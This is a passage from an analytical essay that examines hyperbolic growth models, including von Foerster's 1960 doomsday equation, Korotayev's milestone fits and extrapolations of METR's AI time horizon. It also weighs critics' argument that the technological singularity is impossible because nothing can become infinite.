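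Rein Taagepera's (1979) model of population, technology and resources, also in Sandberg's survey, includes hyperbolic growth as one phase. Growth is hyperbolic while population and technology are small and resources are plentiful. If resources run out first, population levels off and probably declines. If population becomes large while resources remain, growth becomes a double exponential. Taagepera noted that the model avoids an infinity but still has crises, in which growth may switch from one kind to another within a very short time.

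### Adding a ceiling

We can check how much of the growth depends on the infinity by removing it. Start with dx/dt = x², with x = 1 at time 0, and add a factor that brings growth to a halt at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = x²(1 − x/K).

With K = 1,000,000, the new factor is almost exactly 1 at the start, so the two equations begin alike. The integral gives the time needed to reach any level X below the ceiling:

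t = 1 − 1/X + (1/K) log[X(K − 1)/(K − X)].

Without the ceiling, the time is just 1 − 1/X, and everything after that is the delay that the ceiling causes.

| Level | Time without a ceiling | Time with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.900002 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999007 |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 1.000002 |
| 500,000 | 0.999998 | 1.000012 |
| 900,000 | 0.999999 | 1.000015 |
| Infinity | 1 | never |

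At t = 1, when the original equation gives infinity, x is about 87,000. It never reaches a million, and no quantity in the model is ever infinite. But if one unit of time is a year, the ceiling delays the hundred-thousandfold increase by only about six minutes. If the unit is 50 years, which corresponds to initial growth of 2 per cent a year, the delay is about five hours.

Proving that x cannot become infinite therefore does not show that x will stay small or grow slowly. In the finite version, the relative growth rate still rises from 1 to 250,000 before it falls. Anyone who worried about the first equation because of what happens before x reaches infinity has almost as much reason to worry about the second.

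However, the result depends on the height of the ceiling. With K = 10, x is about 4.8 at t = 1 and does not reach 9 until t = 1.33. Its relative growth rate starts at 0.9, peaks at 2.5 and then declines, so x follows a fairly ordinary S-curve, even though it at first appeared to be approaching infinity. This gentle transition also counts against reading every singularity in a model as a sign of abrupt change.

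Nothing in the example makes a ceiling of a million more realistic than a ceiling of ten. For AI, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several things that might stop growth, including the limits of intelligence itself, the limits of a particular kind of chip or algorithm, a shortage of training data, and shortcomings in the AI that began the process. Some of these could stop growth far below the limits set by physics.

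The example also assumes that growth follows x². If ideas became harder to find, growth might follow x² for a while and then slow to an exponential or less, long before it came near any ceiling. Sandberg points out that equations with increasing returns easily produce infinities, so unsurprisingly the literature contains many of them. The claim that research or an economy has such returns, and keeps them over a range wide enough to matter, needs evidence.

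## Trend lines that reach infinity: world population and AI task length

The usual evidence for increasing returns comes from history. If a quantity has grown hyperbolically for centuries, anyone can fit a curve to the record and find the date when the curve reaches infinity. Several people have published such dates. The most famous, for world population, was Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. A more recent curve of the same kind describes the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite value would be much less strange for task length than for population.

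### From data points to a date

Fitting a hyperbola, N = K/(T − t)^k, to records of a quantity N means finding the constants K, k and T. In the simplest case, k is 1 and 1/N = (T − t)/K, so a graph of 1/N against the date t is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at T. Two points are enough to draw the line, and neither has to be near T.

World population was about 1 billion in 1800 and 3 billion in 1960. If N is the population in billions, 1/N fell from 1 to 1/3 in those 160 years. At that pace, 1/N would take another 80 years to fall to zero, so T is 2040. If population reached its first billion in 1820 instead, T moves to 2030.

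With more data and an unknown k, we plot N against the time remaining, T − t, both on logarithmic scales, and look for the T that makes the points lie on a straight line. The slope of the line gives k. A least-squares fit automates this, and it yields a date whether or not whatever drove the growth continues.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from a reason to expect such a curve. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, so that a population follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do. People, however, communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A bigger coalition might be a more effective one, in which case the growth rate would rise with the number of people:

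(dN/dt)/N = a₀N^(1/k).

The solution is the hyperbola above. When k is 1, this is the same power law that Kremer derived from economics three decades later.

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The typical error was about 7 per cent. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates in round figures.

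| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For decades this was a good forecast by the standards of the field. The economist Javier Birchenall writes in a *Science* essay that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s (quoted in Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the historian Alan MacEachern dates the first signs of failure to about 1993. Willms' *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994.

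But the formula closely matched the actual population in the mid-1990s because the two curves were crossing. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026, or 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 per cent by 1994, so the population first rose above the formula's curve and then lost its lead. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen on von Foerster: "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

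Goodman's rule that a model must fail some time before the date when it reaches infinity therefore held, and this model failed about sixty years before that date. For half of that period, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the model was working well.

### What the authors meant by "doomsday"

The paper defines doomsday as the date T when N "goes to infinity" and "the clever population annihilates itself". On its face, this is a literal mathematical singularity. Two weeks later, Science News reported it literally under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

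The paper's more careful subtitle states that population will approach infinity on that date if it grows as it has for two millennia. The most quoted line, that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", doesn't require an infinite population, because crowding would kill everyone while the population was still finite. The paper gives the Earth's land area as 52.7 million square miles. One day before T, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, each with 2.2 square metres of land. An hour before T, each would have less than a tenth of a square metre.

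The paper also contains jokes. It gives an exact date, which was von Foerster's birthday, as Cohen told Gibbs, even though the fitted value of T had an error of five and a half years either way. It also runs the formula backwards and finds that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at 24 billion years at most.

It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and leaves the question open. MacEachern writes that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, "never broke character" in public. He once sent *Science* a withering rebuttal of a letter, then had to rewrite it hurriedly when the editors told him the letter was a joke too. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von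 Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he wanted to show how hopeless a stationary model was and to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources limited it.

The end of the paper supports Rocha. Von Foerster and his students propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level, and calculate that this would require roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Proposing a remedy implies that they saw T as the consequence of a trend people could change, not as an unavoidable date.

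Some early critics objected to the infinity. As The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts, demographers pointed out that population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This is true, but it rules out very little of the curve. The formula's doubling time is about half the time remaining, so it drops below nine months only in the last year and a half, when the predicted population is already 120 billion. The criticism that mattered was about birth rates in the finite part of the curve.

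When the predicted day came, Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which called for lower birth rates. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reprint of an article by MacEachern. So the reduction has more or less happened, though without the peoplo-stat the paper proposed.

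Researchers in Vienna marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" whose agenda included superintelligent computers, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). Birchenall, who had made the connection to AI in his essay, thinks von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own period for permanent ones. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports that Birchenall recommends the same caution about AI, because its present rate of progress may be real but will not necessarily lead to ever faster growth. He also points out that a forecast depends on the period chosen, since someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

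### Milestones and world output

Population at least is something one can count. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, fitted a hyperbola to Kurzweil's list of milestones, the one behind the *Countdown to Singularity* chart. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, published the result, and his slides for *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2022) give the equation as

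y = 2.054/x^1.003,

where y is the number of milestones per year and x is the number of years left until 2029. What becomes infinite here is a rate. Ten years before the date the formula gives one milestone every five years, and one year before it gives two a year.

The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.9989 (1 would be perfect), but this is weak support for 2029. Moving the date to 2129 would change x by only 0.01% for a milestone that happened a million years ago. The ancient milestones make the line long and straight but barely constrain T. The estimate of T therefore depends almost entirely on the few most recent milestones, and someone had to choose which recent events to include.

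The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a similar list. The hyperbola Korotayev fitted to that list reaches infinity in about 2027, which isn't Panov's own date. An earlier set of Korotayev's slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), puts the "Panov–Diakonov" singularity in 2004. Two fits to much the same history can therefore give dates more than twenty years apart.

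P2P Foundation's *Mathematical Models to Calculate the Acceleration of Innovation Across Time* reproduces a passage in which Korotayev sees better grounds for treating 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution will begin a systematic, long-term slowdown, than for expecting infinitely many milestones that year. An interview in Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked* gives the same interpretation but dates the singularity to 2018, with another wave of acceleration due to begin in 2030 and end in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

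This is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by a technological singularity. It is also an addition to the equation, in which the pace rises all the way to T. Population is the one case we can check, and its growth did go from accelerating to slowing, but about six decades before the fitted date. If milestones behaved the same way, their pace could have started slowing well before now, and this would be hard to notice because people tend to recognise milestones only in retrospect.

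World output leads to a later date. David Roodman's 2020 study of gross world product over the past twelve thousand years added random shocks to a hyperbolic growth model, which produced a range of dates with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output either. The shocks improve on a single curve by showing how widely T can vary even if the model is correct, but they don't measure how likely the model is to stop being correct, as happened to von Foerster's model.

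### Doublings that get shorter

Infinite people and infinite output are impossible in any ordinary sense. The measure that people now extrapolate most often in AI, the "time horizon", is different. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, for a model to complete it half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and usually does better on shorter ones.

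Horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. AI 2027, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a timelines forecast that extended METR's trend. In one version, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/0.1 = 40 months. The table starts from a horizon of one hour and counts 2,000 working hours to the year.

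| Doublings | Horizon | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months, if every doubling takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 hours | 13.8 | 16 |
| 10 | half a working year | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | about 500 working years | 35.1 | 80 |
| 40 | about 550 million working years | 39.4 | 160 |
| No limit | infinite | 40 | never |

The blogger titotal criticised this curve in 2025, and the forecasters replied. The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the original forecast, also allows doubling times to shorten.

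Part of the difficulty with the curve is that the 40 months depend only on the length of the first doubling and the 10 per cent by which each later one shrinks. The present horizon makes no difference, so the horizon of an AI that could manage only one-second tasks would also reach infinity in 40 months. It also doesn't matter much how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace a human researcher. If one person says half a working year and another says 500 years, their forecasts are only nine months apart, compared with 40 months if every doubling took the same time.

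The date therefore depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent figure. At 5 per cent the curve reaches infinity in 80 months, and at 15 per cent in about 27. A forecaster who chooses this kind of curve has to defend that figure. If he varies only the other assumptions, the date will seem more robust than it is.

The forecast is for a finite level of skill, which the curve reaches before it diverges, so it is not a prediction of infinite ability. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in an update of 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that can match the employees of an AI company, some time in 2027. One can accept or reject that date without any view on what happens to the horizon at month 40.

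### When infinity means no mistakes

There is also an argument that the horizon really could become infinite. If an AI can do every task a person can do, however long the task takes, then its horizon has no finite value. Anyone who expects such an AI by some date must therefore expect the horizon to become infinite by then, whereas an exponential trend stays finite at every date.

Ord explains why this isn't paradoxical by comparing the time horizon with mean time between failures, the engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, at a steady rate of one every M hours of work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is exp(−t/M), which equals one half when t is about 0.69M. Now suppose the rate of mistakes falls linearly to zero over five years.

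| Year | Fatal mistakes per 1,000 hours | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90.5% | 6.9 hours |
| 1 | 80 | 92.3% | 8.7 hours |
| 2 | 60 | 94.2% | 11.6 hours |
| 3 | 40 | 96.1% | 17.3 hours |
| 4 | 20 | 98.0% | 34.7 hours |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column follows a hyperbola with a singularity in year 5, but the two columns before it show steady improvement in the same machine. This is a coordinate singularity, like the one at a black hole's event horizon, and it results from the choice of measure.

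Changing the scale removes an infinity only if the end point has a finite value on the new scale. A logarithmic axis doesn't work because, as Ord notes, the logarithm of a quantity goes to infinity whenever the quantity does, so the singularity stays at the same date. Plotting von Foerster's curve as land per person would work, since that falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero in November 2026. But zero land per person is as impossible as infinitely many people, whereas a machine that makes no mistakes at a certain kind of task is at least conceivable.

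An infinite time horizon is conceivable, but that doesn't mean it will arrive by any particular date. If the rate of mistakes halved every year instead of falling by a fixed amount, it would never reach zero, and the horizon would double every year forever. Ord accepts that many systems never become perfectly reliable. But an infinite horizon on METR's measure may not require perfection. An AI that detected and corrected its own errors might succeed at 60 per cent of tasks however long they were, and its 50 per cent horizon would then be infinite.

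An AI's task horizon could literally reach infinity without an intelligence explosion, and the AI might still be less intelligent than a person. METR's tasks are routine professional work on a computer, and Ord points out that a system could do all of them reliably while lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning or to learn from few examples. Another system might do much harder work with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that a longer horizon would do much to shorten the generation times on which his theorem depends, because the horizon measures duration, not speed.

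METR couldn't currently observe this if it happened. The tasks in its test take humans up to 16 hours, and Ord reports that METR says the current version can't estimate horizons beyond that. Sixteen hours is only four doublings from one hour. In the first AI table, the trend with shrinking doubling times reaches 16 hours about ten weeks before the trend with constant ones. The much larger differences further down the table are at lengths beyond METR's longest tasks.

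## The objection that nothing can become infinite

An AI that never made a fatal mistake would have an infinite time horizon, but nobody can tell a similar story about computing power, intelligence or economic output. Many critics think this is enough to refute the technological singularity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The technological singularity would be an event in which some quantity becomes infinite.
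2. No quantity of the relevant kind can become infinite.
3. So there will be no technological singularity.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The second premise, that computing power, intelligence, output and their growth rates stay finite at every date, is also hard to dispute, and almost everyone who has written about the singularity accepts it. It is limited to these quantities, so it could be true even if the universe is infinitely large.

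The objection therefore depends on whether its first premise describes anyone who predicts a singularity. Suppose a proponent expects machines to become a thousand times more capable than people within thirty years. The second premise is still true, but it does not contradict her forecast, because a thousand is finite.

### Vinge's replies in 1998

Vinge explicitly rejected the first premise. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment on the concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each.

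Vinge denied three times that he meant an infinity. When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that a simple "resistive term" in an equation can remove any singularity, Vinge agreed that his version did not require anything to become infinite. He told the writer Damien Broderick that he had in mind the singularities of general relativity, places where "a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". When Peter McCluskey complained about the word's mathematical connotations, Vinge conceded that the suggestion of something going infinite was probably the word's "greatest weakness", and said he "certainly did not mean" it.

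Anyone who uses the argument from infinity against Vinge is therefore attacking a claim he disowned in 1998. Several later critics still started from that argument.

### From "not infinite" to "not faster than exponential"

*Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* is the first in a series of blog posts that the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in January 2018 for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten considers a literal singularity, in which the growth rate of machine intelligence becomes infinite, only "as a first step", and says he knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. He then asks what else the word might mean and leaves the answer to the next post.

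Felten remarks in passing that "virtually nothing" in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment on the post. He pointed out that world population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Under exponential growth, the doubling time would have stayed the same.

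Sandberg reports more evidence for Christiano's view. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee argued in 1975 that power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting had all grown super-exponentially, even though each individual technology followed an S-curve. But Sandberg also describes work by Hanson that partly supports Felten. Hanson found that three exponential modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, fit the history of world output better than a hyperbola. If Hanson is right, growth was exponential most of the time and accelerated only in two relatively short transitions. Even so, the doubling time fell by a factor of about 35,000 over the whole period.

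Felten's remark is thus reasonable for the past few decades, when output grew roughly exponentially and population growth slowed, but wrong about the long run. This error does not undermine his case against an infinite growth rate, because he also notes, correctly, that super-exponential growth need not produce a singularity.

In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten says he has ruled out "faster-than-exponential growth" and takes exponential growth as the obvious alternative. But his first post only gave reasons to doubt an infinite growth rate, and there is a wide range of finite possibilities between that and a constant doubling time. Felten's example of ordinary growth is an economy that expands by 3 per cent a year and doubles in 23 years. If its growth rate climbed to 100 per cent a year and stayed there, the economy would double every year, but its output would still be finite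 at every date. Christiano asked about this range, and thought most people would call a large enough rise in growth rates a singularity.

Felten's best argument, which doesn't involve infinity, is that machine intelligence might grow barely faster than linearly. He observes that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, intelligence might increase at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after a time T it would have grown only about as fast as T log T.

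However, this argument depends on how we measure skill. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. So a program that gains points steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but it isn't obvious which scale would be natural for skill at designing machines.

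### Two more arguments that start from infinity

In *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013), Baird, a physicist at West Texas A&M University, answers "never". Baird defines the singularity as a hypothetical event in which technological advances become "essentially infinite", and describes exponential growth as the supposed route to it. But exponential growth is finite at every date. If "essentially infinite" just means very large, showing that infinity is impossible does not show that the singularity will never occur, and Baird would need to say how large is too large to be possible.

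Baird illustrates the limits on growth with a bridge that the wind shakes at its natural frequency. In his account, the oscillations grow exponentially until the bridge breaks, long before they could stretch it infinitely far. This is a good example of growth that has to stop, but the oscillations destroy the bridge while they are still finite, so an engineer who predicted the collapse would have been right. Baird's other three objections are that technology as a whole isn't growing exponentially, that trends rarely last, and that human intelligence limits innovation. These don't depend on infinity and would apply equally to a prediction of large finite growth.

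Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, written by someone who trained as a mathematician, also objects to the word because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time. The essay accepts the underlying idea and tries to restate it without an infinity. It claims that feedback loops produce exponentials, not singularities. This is false as a general statement about mathematics, as dx/dt = x² shows.

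The aversion to infinity then affects the forecast. Hanson had estimated that the growth rate of the world economy jumped about 250-fold with agriculture and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution, and he guessed that the next jump would be in the same range. The Foresight essay objects that a series of roughly equal jumps leads to a mathematical singularity, which is true if every era lasts for about the same number of doublings. If the industrial era lasts 150 years and the economy grows a hundred times faster in each later era than in the one before, the next era takes 18 months, the one after that takes five and a half days, and all the rest together take about 80 minutes.

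To avoid the infinity, the author makes each jump about a quarter the size of the previous one, so the next is only 15-fold and cuts the economy's doubling time from 15 years to one. But avoiding the infinity doesn't require a smaller next jump, because the infinity arises only if the jumps continue forever. The next jump could be 60-fold, cutting the doubling time to three months, and the jumps could start shrinking after that. The pace of progress in computers is a separate reason for choosing one year.

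### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a more elaborate version of the objection. It takes the form of a trilemma, a choice among three unwelcome options, for people who believe that a singularity is likely soon and that we should act to make it go well. The author calls them singularitarians. Their concept of a singularity must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all:

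- If it is literal, the singularity is a mathematical artefact that probably never occurs in nature.
- If it is metaphorical, the data do not favour the prediction over its rivals.
- If it is nonsense, the prediction is meaningless.

The author concludes that we should get rid of the concept.

The argument against a literal singularity is that nothing can become infinite. One of the article's examples is water going down a drain. A simple formula makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, and therefore infinite at the centre. If the water moves at 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres out, the formula gives 10 metres a second at one millimetre, and the speed of light at a distance smaller than an atom. The formula obviously fails before then, so the infinite speed is an artefact, but the water in a real whirlpool does speed up a great deal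 as it approaches the middle.

The author concedes that some proponents worded their claims carefully. Ulam wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and Kurzweil denied that there would be any mathematical discontinuity. The author therefore claims only that some singularitarians conflate the two senses or encourage others to do so. The clearest examples given are Yudkowsky's early work and Solomonoff's. The author considers Chalmers and Good milder cases, and thinks Kurzweil slips into the literal sense unintentionally.

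This claim is much weaker than the first premise of the argument from infinity, because a writer can encourage a misreading without asserting what the misreader believes. Most of the names also don't belong on the list. Solomonoff said that the infinity in his equations was a sign that they were breaking down, and Good mentioned no infinite quantity at all. Kurzweil is listed because a hyperbola with a singularity in 2029 fits his milestones, but Korotayev fitted that curve, and Kurzweil had already rejected a similar extrapolation from the same chart. Only the early Yudkowsky clearly invited a literal reading without also correcting it.

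The article also applies its categories inconsistently. It places Bostrom under the metaphorical option and Solomonoff under the literal one, although both men's equations reach infinity. In Bostrom's equation, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Both men also said their equations would stop holding before they reached infinity.

### Does Chalmers want it both ways?

The author treats Chalmers as a special case because he is consistently aware of the problem. Chalmers says that physics forbids his infinite explosion, and he argues only for something close to it. The author objects that "you cannot have your cake and eat it": if Chalmers means the singularity literally, he must admit that it will never occur, and if he doesn't, he faces the objections to the metaphorical sense.

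This objection doesn't seriously weaken Chalmers's forecast, because his main argument, from AI to AI++, needs only finitely many steps. The argument would still hold if his article left out the infinite explosion.

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his one-gram tumour doubles in size every three months, and that at this rate it would outweigh him in a little over four years. She adds that this can't happen, and recommends an operation. Nobody would accuse her of contradicting herself. The impossible end point helps her explain how fast the tumour is growing, and the tumour would become dangerous long before then.

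The charge is stronger against Chalmers's use of the name. He says that only an infinite explosion would truly deserve to be called a singularity, then uses the word for a finite one because the two are similar. The name gives the finite explosion some of the drama of the infinite one. That is a fair complaint about presentation, but it is no reason to think his conclusion is false.

The choice between literal and metaphorical is also incomplete, because metaphors commonly become technical terms. "Black hole" began as a figure of speech but now has a technical definition, so a physicist can use it literally without believing that space contains a hole. Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" works the same way, since he defines it as an intelligence explosion.

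The article anticipates this move when discussing Hanson, who has used "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from past trends, including the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. It compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that a word means whatever he chooses. But Humpty Dumpty explained what he meant by "glory" only after confusing her. A writer who defines a term first and keeps to that definition can fairly claim to have avoided this fault.

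### The article's other two options

The article's case against the metaphorical sense focuses on what Amnon Eden and colleagues (2012) called the argument from acceleration. According to this argument, technology has long been accelerating, there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades, and if it does, it will transform our bodies, minds and societies. The author replies that the same data fit a logistic curve, which eventually levels off. This is a real objection that doesn't depend on infinity. But if the data fit both curves, they can't show that growth will level off soon, and the author has to rely on a supposed natural law of logistic growth to choose between them.

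A proponent could also replace the argument from acceleration with a different one. The author finds it hard to imagine an alternative with as much influence. Yet the article has already quoted one, Good's argument that machines will design better machines, which does not extrapolate any trend. The article discusses Good only under the literal option, so it never tests the argument in the finite form in which Good made it.

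The case for the last option is that the concept may be too obscure for predictions about it to be tested. Some predictions are certainly that vague, but Vinge predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, so his prediction can be tested. The author also grants that, even if all talk of a singularity is nonsense, we might still end up with machines of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considers the main part of the prediction.

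### Nine meanings, of which one is infinite

The article mostly uses "metaphorical" to mean rapid exponential growth, but many other meanings are in use. Sandberg's survey lists nine, along with some of the people who use them.

| Meaning | What it refers to | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change | Kurzweil, John Smart |
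| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Gary Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Superintelligence | The arrival of something smarter than people | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | A future that we cannot forecast from what we know now | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, such as a successor to humanity | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
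| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity brings larger payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | The moment when growth stops accelerating and starts to slow | Theodore Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time | "Few, if any" |

The first premise of the argument from infinity applies only to infinite progress. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so to ignore it as unphysical.

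His survey also suggests why critics make this mistake. Sandberg labels each kind of model with the meanings it illustrates, and he includes "infinite progress" among the labels for five of the eighteen, including Moravec's equations and Solomonoff's. Someone who looked only at the equations would find many infinities and might reasonably assume that the modelers believed in them.

The meanings can also conflict. Proof that technological growth must soon slow down would count against accelerating change and confirm the inflexion point. It would have little bearing on superintelligence, which could arrive while growth was slowing. So there is no general answer to whether "the singularity" will happen.

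Bostrom had already reduced the main meanings to three in his contribution to the 1998 discussion, which Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, quotes:

- Verticality is a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability is a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

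Bostrom described the speed of development as "extremely great", so even verticality, despite its name, is finite. He thought Vinge probably believed all three claims, but that it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. Bostrom considered it a purely verbal question whether there has been a singularity if machines surpass us and technology advances rapidly, but we can still forecast the results. He thought the question was still worth settling so that people don't talk past one another.

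Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. By his definition, then, a singularity doesn't require very fast growth, let alone infinite growth.

### What the critics get right

The critics still have a good case against the word, because the most influential writers who chose it knew what it meant in mathematics and are partly to blame if readers take it literally. Vinge was a mathematician. Kurzweil introduced the word to his readers through the function 1/x and called the event the "nearly vertical phase" of a curve. Tyler reproduces Kurzweil's diagram of the "mass use of inventions" to illustrate growth that seems to approach infinity at a particular date.

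USC's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the singularity is named after the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress. It then describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential, but an exponential function has no such point. It also quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billion-fold by 2045, which would be a huge but finite increase of about 30 doublings.

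A word with many meanings can also make a weak argument look strong. Suppose someone argues from the growth of computing power that the singularity is near, then says that superhuman minds will exist after the singularity, and finally that nobody can know anything about life beyond it. "Singularity" here means first accelerating change, then superintelligence, then a prediction horizon. Faster computers do not guarantee superhuman minds, and superhuman minds might be partly predictable. The argument needs a reason for each step but gives none, and the repeated word makes this easy to overlook.

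Critics who argue from infinity make a similar shift in meaning. They show that infinite progress is impossible, then conclude that "the singularity" won't happen, as though this also ruled out superintelligence. Proponents and critics can both exploit the ambiguity, and probably neither side always notices.

The claim that the future is unknowable also discourages people from thinking about it. Hanson told Vinge that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds himself, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow enough for people to influence it.

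### Proposals to drop the word

Some people who object to the word "singularity" accept much of what its users predict. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, the novelist Ramez Naam thinks smarter-than-human AI would be "very cool", though he expects it to be harder to build than enthusiasts believe. He dislikes the word because in mathematics it suggests division by zero, where a value jumps from finite to infinite.

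Tyler thinks the word "singularity" is embarrassing and makes futurists look incompetent. He says "practically no futurists" support the idea of infinite growth, so his essay, despite its title, is mainly an attack on terminology. He expects exponential growth to continue for a long time and produce marvels, but he objects that an exponential curve has no special point and that "singular" wrongly suggests an event that can happen only once. He also doubts that our ability to predict will fail at a particular date, because different things are predictable over different periods.

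Tyler would go back to Good's term "intelligence explosion". He argues that explosions begin with exponential growth and eventually peter out, so the metaphor doesn't imply an infinity. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* also uses Good's term, because "technological singularity" has come to mean too many things. "Intelligence explosion" is more precise, but it covers only one of Sandberg's nine meanings. It wouldn't suit someone who expects superintelligence to develop slowly, and Tyler himself thinks the explosion has already begun.

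Vinge liked McCluskey's suggestion, "the transcendence", because it avoids any hint of "blowing up to infinity". But he thought its weakness was that people associate transcendence with religion. This was a considerable weakness, since critics already compared the singularity to the Christian Rapture.

The blog post *Better word than "singularity"* (2008) proposes "the Takeoff". It rejects "the Spike", Broderick's name for the event, because a spike on a graph goes up and then straight back down. In a comment, the blogger worries that even "takeoff" may be too mild. He thinks the word should suggest a discontinuity, but finds that people don't realise the discontinuity in Vinge's account is metaphorical. A milder word is less likely to be taken literally, but it may not convey how large a change its users expect.

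Others would keep the term. An earlier post on the same blog, *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, complained that it was wrong for people who understood the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else, but a reader replied that people who don't know the function 1/x can learn what the label means. The reader thought a label only has to be pronounceable and not already taken, and also liked the connotations of the capitalized form, "the Singularity".

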